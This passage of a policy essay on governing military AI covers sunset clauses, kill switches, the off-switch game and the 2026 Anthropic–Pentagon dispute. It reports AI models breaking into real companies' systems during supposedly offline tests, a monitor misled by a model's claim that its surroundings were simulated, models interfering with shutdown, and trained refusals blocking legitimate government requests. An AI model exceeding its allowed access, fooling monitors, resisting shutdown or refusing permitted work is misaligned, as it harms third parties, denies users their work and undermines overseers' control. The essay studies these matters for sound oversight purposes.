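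The government tried again to extend the trial, through a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), from Socialist deputies, would have deleted the two-year extension, but it failed. The trial could then run until the end of 2027.

A few months later the government went further in a public order law known as RIPOST. Its proposal, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), would move the end date to 31 December 2030 and add buildings and public places at lasting risk of attack, such as tourist sites. Local permits for events would last a month and could be renewed. A permit for a place permanently at risk could last as long as the permit for the cameras themselves. Officials would also have to suspend a permit as soon as its conditions no longer held.

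Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, a group of Green and left-wing deputies, proposed keeping the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. Parliament chose 2030 instead. According to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026), the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law, including the extension, on 14 August 2026.

La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes this history as a strategy of small steps, in which each "experiment" makes the next one look normal. The government answers that wider use will test the technology in more varied settings and so improve the final evaluation. A member of the Assemblée nationale's law committee had likewise said there was too little time in 2024.

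The government has a point that a few weeks of Olympics may not be enough to judge software that looks for rare events. But by this reasoning, a good result would justify keeping the software and an unclear one would justify a longer trial, so only a clear failure could end its use, and the burden of proof was back on the opponents. The law had not said in advance how many false alarms would be too many.

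### What researchers have found

Most academic work on these clauses consists of case studies by lawyers, and much of it is discouraging. Emily Berman, an American law professor, argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that end dates had seldom led Congress to reconsider the powers it granted after 2001. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams concluded in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012) that an end date does not by itself produce a careful review.

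For a long time, Australia's experience with detention for questioning supported them. In 2003 Parliament gave the domestic intelligence agency the power to have people detained for this purpose, and set the power to expire after three years. In 2006 it extended the power for ten years. The agency had never used it when Parliament abolished it in 2020, after official reviewers recommended doing so.

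Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974 and set it to expire after six months. Renewals and replacements kept the temporary powers in force for 26 years, until a permanent law took over.

Canada is the main exception. Its 2001 anti-terrorism law let police arrest people to prevent an attack and let judges compel witnesses to testify. Both powers were to expire after five years unless extended. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against an extension, mostly along party lines, and the powers lapsed. Police had never made a preventive arrest under the law. A later government brought both powers back in 2013.

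These studies can't show what would have happened without an end date. The Patriot Act offers a rough comparison, because in 2006 Congress made 14 of its temporary provisions permanent but kept an end date on section 215. Congress has since amended section 215 heavily and let it lapse, while most of the permanent provisions have received little attention. But legislators kept that end date because section 215 was controversial, and the controversy would have attracted attention anyway. They also reformed national security letters, a related power to demand records, even though these never had an end date.

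The record suggests that an end date gives legislators a chance to reconsider a permission, and that they use it when they already know something is wrong. They knew in 2015 because of a leak and in 2024 because of a court opinion. Without similar evidence, they usually renewed the permission.

### How sunsets fail, and what might help

Routine renewal results mostly from missing information. The law can require an independent evaluation and forbid a full renewal until the public has had time to read it. A French amendment on a similar video trial in shops, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, would have put the evaluation online as soon as it was delivered. The shop trial did not become law, but the rule is a good one because it prevents a ministry from withholding an unfavourable report. The law should also state beforehand what result would count as failure. If an unclear result allows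 only one short extension, officials have a reason to run a proper test the first time.

Votes at the deadline favour whoever wants the power, because legislators must either renew all of it or lose it that night. Holding the vote several months earlier leaves time for amendments and for a second attempt if the first fails. Legislators may still delay, so the law can limit them to a short extension if they miss the earlier date.

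A military that uses a system every day also comes to depend on it. After two years of planning strikes with software, a headquarters may no longer have enough people who can do the work without it. Legislators then can't credibly threaten to let the permission lapse. Staged withdrawal makes the threat more believable, because the system loses its functions over weeks while staff take the work back. The US government allowed six months to phase out Claude in 2026. Regular exercises without the software would help more, because staff would still have the old skills when they needed them.

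Expiry is hardest to handle during a war. An enemy can read the end date in the published law and plan around it. Few legislators will vote to take a tool away from soldiers in combat, even if it works badly. But a permanent wartime exception would be worse, because a targeting system does most of its harm in war. Short extensions are a compromise that keeps the system running but makes legislators vote again soon.

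The War Powers Resolution of 1973 shows that a time limit on force depends on how its terms are defined and whether someone is willing to enforce it. The resolution requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to withdraw them within 60 days, or 90 if their safe removal needs more time, unless Congress approves the operation. When the limit approached during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" and continued it.

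### A clause for an AI targeting system

A clause along these lines could govern a decision-support system like Maven. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The permission covers any software that recommends targets for attack in named regions, whatever its maker calls it. It lasts two years.
2. At least once a year, the units that use the software plan a full day of strikes without it.
3. Six months before the permission ends, an auditor from outside the armed forces publishes an evaluation. It gives the number of recommendations, the share that reviewers refused, the time they spent, the share of planted errors they caught and the known harm to civilians. Secret details go to legislators with clearances.
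4. The law sets a minimum for planted errors caught, for example 80 percent. If reviewers fall short, or the evaluation is unclear, the legislature may extend the permission once, for six months.
5. The legislature votes at least 60 days after publication, on a bill about nothing else, and members may propose amendments. If the evaluation is late, they may renew for no more than 90 days.
6. Without a renewal, withdrawal takes 90 days. Commanders may not add regions or types of target during that time. After 30 days the software may no longer propose targets, and staff may use it only to check lists that people have drawn up. After 90 days they switch it off.
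7. During a war, the legislature may extend the permission by 60 days at a time, only for the region where the fighting is. If it cannot meet, the head of government may extend the permission once, for 14 days.
8. Duties to keep records, report incidents and cooperate with investigators have no end date.

Under this clause, a permission that began on 1 January 2028 would end on 31 December 2029. The auditor would publish by 30 June 2029. The legislature could vote from 29 August, which would leave four months to try again if a first bill failed. If every bill failed, staff would switch the software off at the end of March 2030.

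The 90-day limit on renewal after a late evaluation prevents commanders from getting a full renewal by withholding data from the auditor. It also prevents an auditor who dislikes the system from ending its use by failing to report.

Wartime extensions would be a burden. A permission that expired on the first day of the war with Iran would have needed up to five votes over the next nine months. Each would probably have passed, but the first would have been required within two months of the Minab school strike, and legislators could have refused to vote for the extension without an account of the software's part in the strike.

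Legislators could also get round the clause. In most countries a later law can override an earlier one, so a majority could renew the permission overnight inside a budget bill. It would have to repeal the rule about separate votes first, or openly make an exception to it, and opponents could easily explain their complaint to voters. Courts could enforce the rule in a country like France, where the Constitutional Council already strikes out unrelated amendments.

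## Kill switches: stopping a weapon or an AI system

Operators may have less than a minute to stop a drone heading for the wrong building. A sunset clause, which ends a permission over weeks or months, is too slow for this, so they need a kill switch. The Senate's draft defense bill would require a way to end an engagement but does not specify how it should work. Engineers have built stopping devices into nuclear weapons, rockets and mines for decades, and the history of those devices is the best guide to how a kill switch for military AI might fail.

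### Six kinds of switch

| Switch | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abort command | An operator calls off a Harop, a newer relative of the Harpy, during its attack | A working radio link and enough time before impact |
| Group recall | One order sends a group of drones home | Every drone receiving the order |
| Server shutdown | Staff end a model's processes or cut its network access | Nobody running another copy |
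| Link-loss stop | A drone lands when it stops receiving a signal | Commanders accepting that jamming will trigger it |
| Expiry | A mine destroys itself after a set time | A reliable timer or battery |
| Arming code | A nuclear weapon stays inert until someone enters a code | The user not already having the code |

An abort, a recall and a server shutdown each need someone to give an order. A drone that lands when it loses its link and a mine that destroys itself are fail-safe, because nobody has to act to stop them. A weapon with an arming code is harmless until someone enters the code.

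Recalling a group of armed drones is hard because one missed message leaves a drone in the air. If each of 50 drones has a 98 percent chance of receiving the order, the chance that all 50 receive it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Sending the order three times would almost solve the problem if the failures were independent, but a drone behind a hill or in a jammed area will probably miss all three.

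One weapon may need several of these switches. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks, may shift between a mode in which a person authorises the attack and one in which AI carries it out. An abort button designed for the first mode may be too slow for the second.

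### Ninety-five seconds

Every commanded stop involves five steps. Someone has to notice the fault, decide to stop the weapon, prove they have the authority, and send the command, which then has to take effect. Suppose a drone picks the wrong target and will strike it 40 seconds later. The times below are invented.

| Step | Ordinary crew | Crew with alarms and preset rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 45 seconds | 10 seconds |
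| Decide | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Prove authority | 15 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Send the command | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Take effect | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 95 seconds | 30 seconds |

The ordinary crew needs 95 seconds to stop the drone, which strikes 55 seconds before the stop takes effect. A faster radio would make no difference, because the strike comes 5 seconds before anyone notices a problem. The second crew stops the drone with 10 seconds to spare, mostly because it notices the fault sooner.

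A late stop can still save lives. If the drone carries several bombs and picks a new wrong target after each strike, it will hit targets at 40 and 80 seconds, but the ordinary crew's command will prevent the third strike, due at 120 seconds. If 20 drones had the same software fault, 40 strikes would land before the crew's command prevented the third round.

The other way to fix the timing is to slow the weapon down. If the drone had to wait two minutes between choosing a target and attacking it, even the ordinary crew would have 25 seconds to spare. That delay is reasonable for an attack on a building, but a ship's gun could not wait that long to fire at a missile.

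### Nobody presses a switch for a fault they haven't seen

In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic reported in September that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Staff could have ended any run with a simple command, but they did not know anything was wrong.

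According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing old records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and halted all such tests the same day. But they did not find the first incident, from January, until August, about seven months after it happened, because their initial search had missed the relevant records. The two victims that the company had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins either.

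Automatic monitors can shorten that delay, but some can be misled. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, those designed to block dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which checked the models' written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

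The most dependable alarms for a weapon don't rely on the weapon's own data about what it is doing. A separate receiver can compare a drone's position with the permitted area and sound an alarm when the drone crosses the boundary. This would not catch a wrong target inside the area, such as the school in Minab, which had been mislabelled for years.

### What rocket launches have learned

Large rockets usually carry explosives so that a safety officer or an onboard computer can destroy them if they go off course. A person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an automatic system takes milliseconds, according to O'Callaghan, a science journalist who surveyed these systems for *Aerospace America*. In August 1998, a Titan IV rocket lost control about 40 seconds after launch from Florida, and officers had ordered its destruction by 45 seconds after launch.

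Safety officers can decide this quickly because analysts work out before launch where debris would fall and draw limits on a map. During the flight, the officer mainly has to judge whether the rocket is about to cross one of those limits. Armed forces could prepare for autonomous weapons in a similar way, although it is much easier to define when a rocket has left its path than when a target has stopped being lawful.

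The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the collected rules of American government agencies, also required an analysis showing that a rocket's destruct system, its kill switch, had a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95 percent confidence level. Proving this by trials alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successful trials, so engineers calculate the reliability largely from tests of the parts.

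Current American rules require more reliable flight safety systems for more dangerous launches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, considers how many people outside the controlled area a foreseeable failure would be expected to kill or seriously injure. If that number is above 0.01, the rocket needs a highly reliable system. If it is between 0.001 and 0.01, FAA's draft *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025) would accept a predicted reliability of 0.9. The draft counts both destroying a healthy rocket and not destroying a stray one as failures of the system.

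A drone that mistakes an occupied school for a barracks would exceed the higher limit many times over, but American policy on autonomous weapons has no comparable figure for the kill switch. The standard in Directive 3000.09 is "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as intended. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that this is softer than the 2012 wording, which said that testing must "ensure" it. He also notes that the Pentagon now defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels".

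Even when the decision to stop a machine is right and immediate, the machine may not stop in time. In April 2023 SpaceX's first full Starship rocket began to tumble, and its automatic system ordered its destruction. The charges fired, but the rocket held together for about 40 seconds before breaking up over the Gulf of Mexico. A letter from the FAA (2023) to SpaceX confirms the "unexpected delay". Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord. A test of a kill switch therefore has to show that the machine stops, not only that the command arrives.

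### Arming codes

Around 1960, American visitors to NATO air bases in Europe found nuclear bombs loaded on aircraft with foreign pilots at the controls. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The United States then developed coded locks called permissive action links. The first were mechanical locks with three or four digits. Later electronic ones take six or twelve digits, and too many wrong entries disable the weapon. If a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it with a four-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance with a twelve-digit code. Designers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon, so that anyone trying to wire around it would probably ruin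 the bomb.

A lock cannot restrain people who already have the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that until 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that the crews knew it. The Pentagon denied this to Congress, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

In reply, Blair (2015) cited an instruction in a 1973 technical manual for crews to keep the switches at eight zeros under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. According to an official history of Strategic Air Command, the force that ran the missiles, a 1977 programme removed the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with an order to fire. Blair has the better evidence. More importantly, the history shows that before 1977 the code, whatever its digits, was kept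 in the launch centres with the crews it was supposed to restrain.

The change was partly meant to save money. The Air Force wanted fewer crews, which meant each crew would be on alert duty more often. To give them some relief, it decided to let one officer sleep on duty, and it needed a technical safeguard to make up for relaxing the two-person rule.

Blair also writes that if a launch seemed to be starting by itself, a security team would try to stop it by parking a truck on the silo's lid. They hoped the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

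Today a Minuteman needs a code that enables it and then a separate launch command, or "vote", from the crews, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. A weapon that needs an order to launch is safe when communications fail. In October 2010 a control centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). The missiles stayed in their silos. But a weapon that needs a code is useless if the code can't get through. That is one reason the US Navy long did without such locks on its submarines, which are hard to contact at sea.

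A code could unlock a drone's warhead for one area and one afternoon. It would not stop a mistake made after the warhead was unlocked, so the drone would still need another way to be stopped.

### Weapons that expire

Mines were among the first weapons to choose their victims without an operator, and states have agreed numerical limits on how long some of them may last. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of a treaty on conventional weapons, applies the following standard to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery:

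- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first month, but no more than ten may still work after 120 days. The backup, self-deactivation, therefore has to disable at least 99 percent of the mines that fail to self-destruct. It can do this because it only needs an essential part, such as a battery, to run out for good, while self-destruction needs a mechanism to fire. A broken timer doesn't stop the battery from running out, so the two are much less likely to fail together.

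The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless soldiers fence, mark and watch the area and clear the mines before leaving. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar devices only "to the extent feasible" and gives no percentages. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* lists 107 parties.

These are design standards, and the protocol does not provide for inspectors to check them. A mine that meets them can still kill a child twenty days after it is laid. About 160 states have gone further by joining the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Still, the 1996 protocol has features that rules on autonomous weapons generally lack: a deadline, a permitted failure rate and a backup that works by a different principle. Directive 3000.09 requires limits on the time and area of an attack but leaves the figures to commanders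 and designers, and it does not cover mines.

Even without a rule, a drone's battery limits how long it can fly, but its warhead can remain dangerous after the battery dies. A drone that comes down with a live fuse becomes something like a mine. An expiry standard for armed drones would therefore have to cover the warhead as well as the flight.

### When the link is lost

A drone that loses contact with its operator can stop or carry on, and both are dangerous. If it stops, an enemy can disable a whole force with radio jammers. If it carries on, jamming prevents anyone from calling off an attack that has become a mistake.

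In Ukraine, where jamming is intense, both sides have turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator connected without a radio. The cable preserves human control but limits range and can snag or break. Other drones fly the last stretch by themselves after the operator chooses a target, which leaves a short period when nobody can intervene.

Directive 3000.09 allows a jammed drone to keep attacking without contact, but only within set limits on time and area. It must stop at those limits because it can't ask its operator for permission to go beyond them. The 2012 version also said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not select new targets if it lost its communications link. The 2023 version does not state this rule, but it requires senior review of weapons with an autonomous mode unless they are exempt.

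A short time limit achieves little without a tight limit on area. A drone flying at 30 metres a second can cover 18 kilometres in ten minutes, which may take it from an empty training ground to the middle of a city.

| What the weapon does without a link | What an enemy gains by jamming | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Lands or shuts down | Disables it, and may capture it | Troops lose protection |
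| Flies home | Ends the attack | A false navigation signal may lead it elsewhere |
| Attacks only a target a person has already chosen | Little, if the choice came first | Civilians arrive after the link fails |
| Keeps choosing targets until a time limit | Very little | Nobody can correct a mistake |

The automatic response can also go wrong. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland. It should have turned back, but because of a software fault it flew some 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down before it left the country. Shooting down a drone serves as a kill switch that needs no link, but few armies could do this to dozens of drones at once.

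Stopping sometimes costs only money. Suppose jamming would stop 60 percent of a force's attack drones, and the commander needs 100 to get through. Sending 250 would be enough if the jamming affects each drone independently, but a jammer that covers the whole area could stop them all. At $50,000 each, the extra 150 drones would cost $7.5 million, which is a lot for a raid but little compared with the price of a crewed aircraft.

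Weapons that attack people, or buildings where people may be, should therefore stop when they lose contact. There is a much stronger case for letting a ship's gun keep firing at incoming missiles, because it targets only objects and the ship could be lost if it stops. If an operator has already chosen the target and the drone is seconds away, finishing the attack adds less risk than it would after an hour without contact. Each exception needs its own time limit, set before launch.

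The simplest protection against jamming is a person standing next to the weapon with a physical switch. Scharre notes that the 2012 directive exempted automatic base defences from senior review only if people were on site and could shut them down by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition for defences linked by a network.

### Would a machine let people switch it off?

In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That works only if the machine does not prevent it. A machine could resist shutdown even without a fear of death, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while the machine is running. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

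*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out when a machine would have a reason not to interfere with its off switch. A robot considering an action can act at once and bypass human control, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for them.

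Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −12. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.
- Waiting for a person who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by waiting because the person uses the switch to block the action only when it would do harm, which gives the robot information it lacks.

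Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4.8e, or 6 − 10.8e. This equals 1.2, the value of acting at once, when e is about 0.44, so waiting is worse than acting at once if the person errs more often than that. If the person approves everything, waiting is also worth exactly 1.2, so the machine gains nothing by waiting. Automation bias therefore weakens the machine's incentive to wait as well as the quality of the review.

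The more confident the robot is, the less human error it will tolerate.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also give a formula for people who make mistakes, when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

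σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and C is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain about the action's value, and less reason when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad, especially if the person often overrules it.

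A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off button.

#### Assumptions and objections

The game assumes that the robot's only goal is to serve the person, that the person knows enough to judge the action, that waiting has no downside, and that being switched off does no harm. In war, switching a system off often does harm, for instance when an air-defence system stops during an attack. If being switched off were worth −5 in the example, waiting for a human who never errs would be worth 4 instead of 6, and the tolerable error rate would drop from 44 to about 24 percent.

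Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot too unsure of what people want becomes ineffective, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn only from a person pressing the switch. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

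A programming error can also remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this can happen when programmers wrongly specify the robot's assumptions about what people might want. This is a serious weakness because a switch is needed most when the designers have made a mistake.

A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), models a less ideal human, who communicates preferences to the robot and may reason imperfectly. It finds that with such a person, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but it does not show that uncertainty is enough. It leaves open what happens when the two interact repeatedly, as a commander and a military system would.

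The theory also does not cover whether the person should be obeyed. A machine that deferred perfectly to a criminal general would stop only when the general wanted it to.

Today's language models are not built as robots of this kind, so the theorem doesn't guarantee how they will behave. It is still a good reason to train models not to be overconfident. But a military shouldn't make its switch depend on the model's cooperation. The switch should be a separate circuit that cuts power, network access or the connection to the weapon's trigger, and the model should be unable to change it.

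### Hijacking the switch

A switch that can stop a whole force is a valuable target. An enemy who learned the command could ground every drone on the first day of a war, or shut down air defences minutes before a raid.

This fear helps explain why nuclear missiles on duty carry no destruct system, although test missiles do. In July 2011, officers destroyed an unarmed Minuteman that went astray during a test. The American physicist Sherman Frankel proposed in 1990 that armed missiles should have a similar system, so that any launched by accident or without authorisation could be destroyed. The usual objection is that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy a real retaliatory strike in flight. The chance of that may be tiny, but a country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is reluctant to accept it.

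Even an automatic return home may be open to attack. Iran captured an American RQ-170 spy drone in December 2011, and an Iranian engineer told a newspaper that Iran had jammed the drone's link and then sent it false navigation signals indicating that it was at its base, so it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence settles the matter.

Codes reduce the risk if designers handle them well. Each drone should have its own key, so that an enemy who captures one can't command the rest. Each order should include a number that works only once, or an enemy could record a genuine stop command and broadcast it later. But stricter proof of authority takes more time, and proving authority already took 15 seconds in the 95-second example.

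It makes sense to require less proof to stop a weapon than to start one. One operator might be able to abort a drone's attack, while two officers would have to agree to resume it. If the operator aborted by mistake, only that attack would be lost. But shutting down a defensive system under fire can get the people it protects killed, so two people should have to agree first.

### Copies running elsewhere

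A crashed drone stays out of action, but shutting down an AI model on one server does not stop copies of its files from running on others. A military may run the same model at a headquarters, at a backup site and on laptops in the field. If the model's files are public, other people can run it too, and nobody can recall those copies.

The obvious precaution is a register of copies, with someone responsible for shutting down each one. Software can also require a new permit every day, signed by a central office, and stop when the permit expires. This brings back the lost-link problem, because a unit cut off from headquarters would lose its software after a day. Permits also restrain only honest users, since a thief with the files can remove the check. A separate dispute is whether the company that supplied the model should be able to withhold permits.

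People and weapons can keep using a model's output after the model is shut down. If targeting software produced 300 faulty recommendations in the morning and staff shut it down at noon, the strikes approved before then would still go ahead. A shutdown order therefore has to go to the people and weapons using the output as well as to the server, and someone has to hold every pending strike that relied on that output.

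### Reluctance to press it

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course immediately after launch and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a destruct system. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the Chinese decided not to use it because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. This is one outsider's explanation, but destroying a rocket just above the ground does drop burning debris on whatever is below.

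Two later flights show how hard it can be to decide whether to destroy a rocket when data are missing. In May 2017 a safety officer in New Zealand lost contact with an Electron rocket on its first test flight and ended the flight for safety. A programming error in ground equipment had caused the loss of contact. In January 2018 a European Ariane 5 flew in the wrong direction over a town in French Guiana, and controllers later lost contact with it as well. The people in charge did not destroy it, and they were lucky. Its two satellites reached orbit, though not the planned one.

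A commander with an AI targeting system faces similar pressure. Pressing the switch immediately and visibly disrupts operations, for example by forcing the commander to abandon an attack or leaving a headquarters without its main planning tool, while nobody can identify the people it saved. The longer a force has relied on the system, the greater the disruption.

Written rules make it easier for an officer to stop a weapon, because one who does so when it crosses an agreed limit is following orders and does not have to defend a hunch. At American launch sites, the officer who can destroy a rocket does not work for the people trying to get it to orbit. A targeting cell could similarly separate the officer who can stop a weapon from the people who want the strike to succeed.

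A pause is also easier to order than a permanent shutdown. If an officer can hold all attacks for ten minutes and then resume them, a false alarm delays them by ten minutes. Crews should practise the pause during exercises, including some in which the alarm is false, and commanders should not punish anyone for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

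## Whether a vendor may limit or switch off military AI

A vendor that supplies an armed force with AI may also be able to stop the system or prevent it from doing certain things. In 2026 this possibility led to a court fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model, Claude, the American military was using in a war at the time. The two sides often argued about different things because a vendor can hold three distinct powers.

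### Three powers

A vendor can forbid certain uses in its contract, but the software still works if the customer breaks the terms. The vendor has to find out about a breach before it can complain, sue or end the contract.

A vendor can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. The model then refuses without anyone at the company knowing, and it sometimes refuses people with legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

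A vendor with remote access can change or disable a system while the customer is using it. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

SpaceX has used similar power over Starlink, its satellite internet service, which isn't AI. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted Starlink to cover the sea around Sevastopol so that its forces could attack the Russian fleet there. Elon Musk refused to switch on the coverage, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

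### The "any lawful use" demand

American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of what went wrong between them and its developer, Anthropic, is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Relations were good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

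Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. For instance, they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always forbade two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

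Under such a provision, the law is the only limit on the military's use of a model, and the government interprets the law unless a court steps in. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so lawful uses could include a weapon that chooses human targets by itself.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can already buy location data from brokers without a warrant, and software could combine millions of those records into a history of each person's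 movements.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to the military and as essential to it.

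Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI, a rival, announced its own Pentagon deal.

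The war with Iran began the following morning, with Claude still in the military's software. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 1 September. It is unclear whether the removal is complete.

Even then, the two sides kept negotiating. On 4 March Michael, whose four-page memo had justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

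### What Anthropic could actually do

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden "backdoors". Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how. The evidence that nobody rebutted was that:

- the two limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them
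- once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down
- Anthropic could not see what military users typed. A monitor in the government version scored requests for risk, but the company could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything
- a deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic can only offer a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

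By the end of the case, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic therefore had no remote access and could not check compliance with its contractual limit. The Pentagon had a better argument about trained refusals, because a model that refuses a task during an operation does the same damage as one that somebody has switched off. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an opinion of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, points out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

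That argument has limits. The best-documented refusals, at the public health agency, involved the commercial model, while the military had its own version. Testing can also find many unwanted refusals before deployment, though not all.

Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission, in real time, for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, he was right to object, because someone in San Francisco would have had to understand a secret operation and rule on it, possibly within minutes. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

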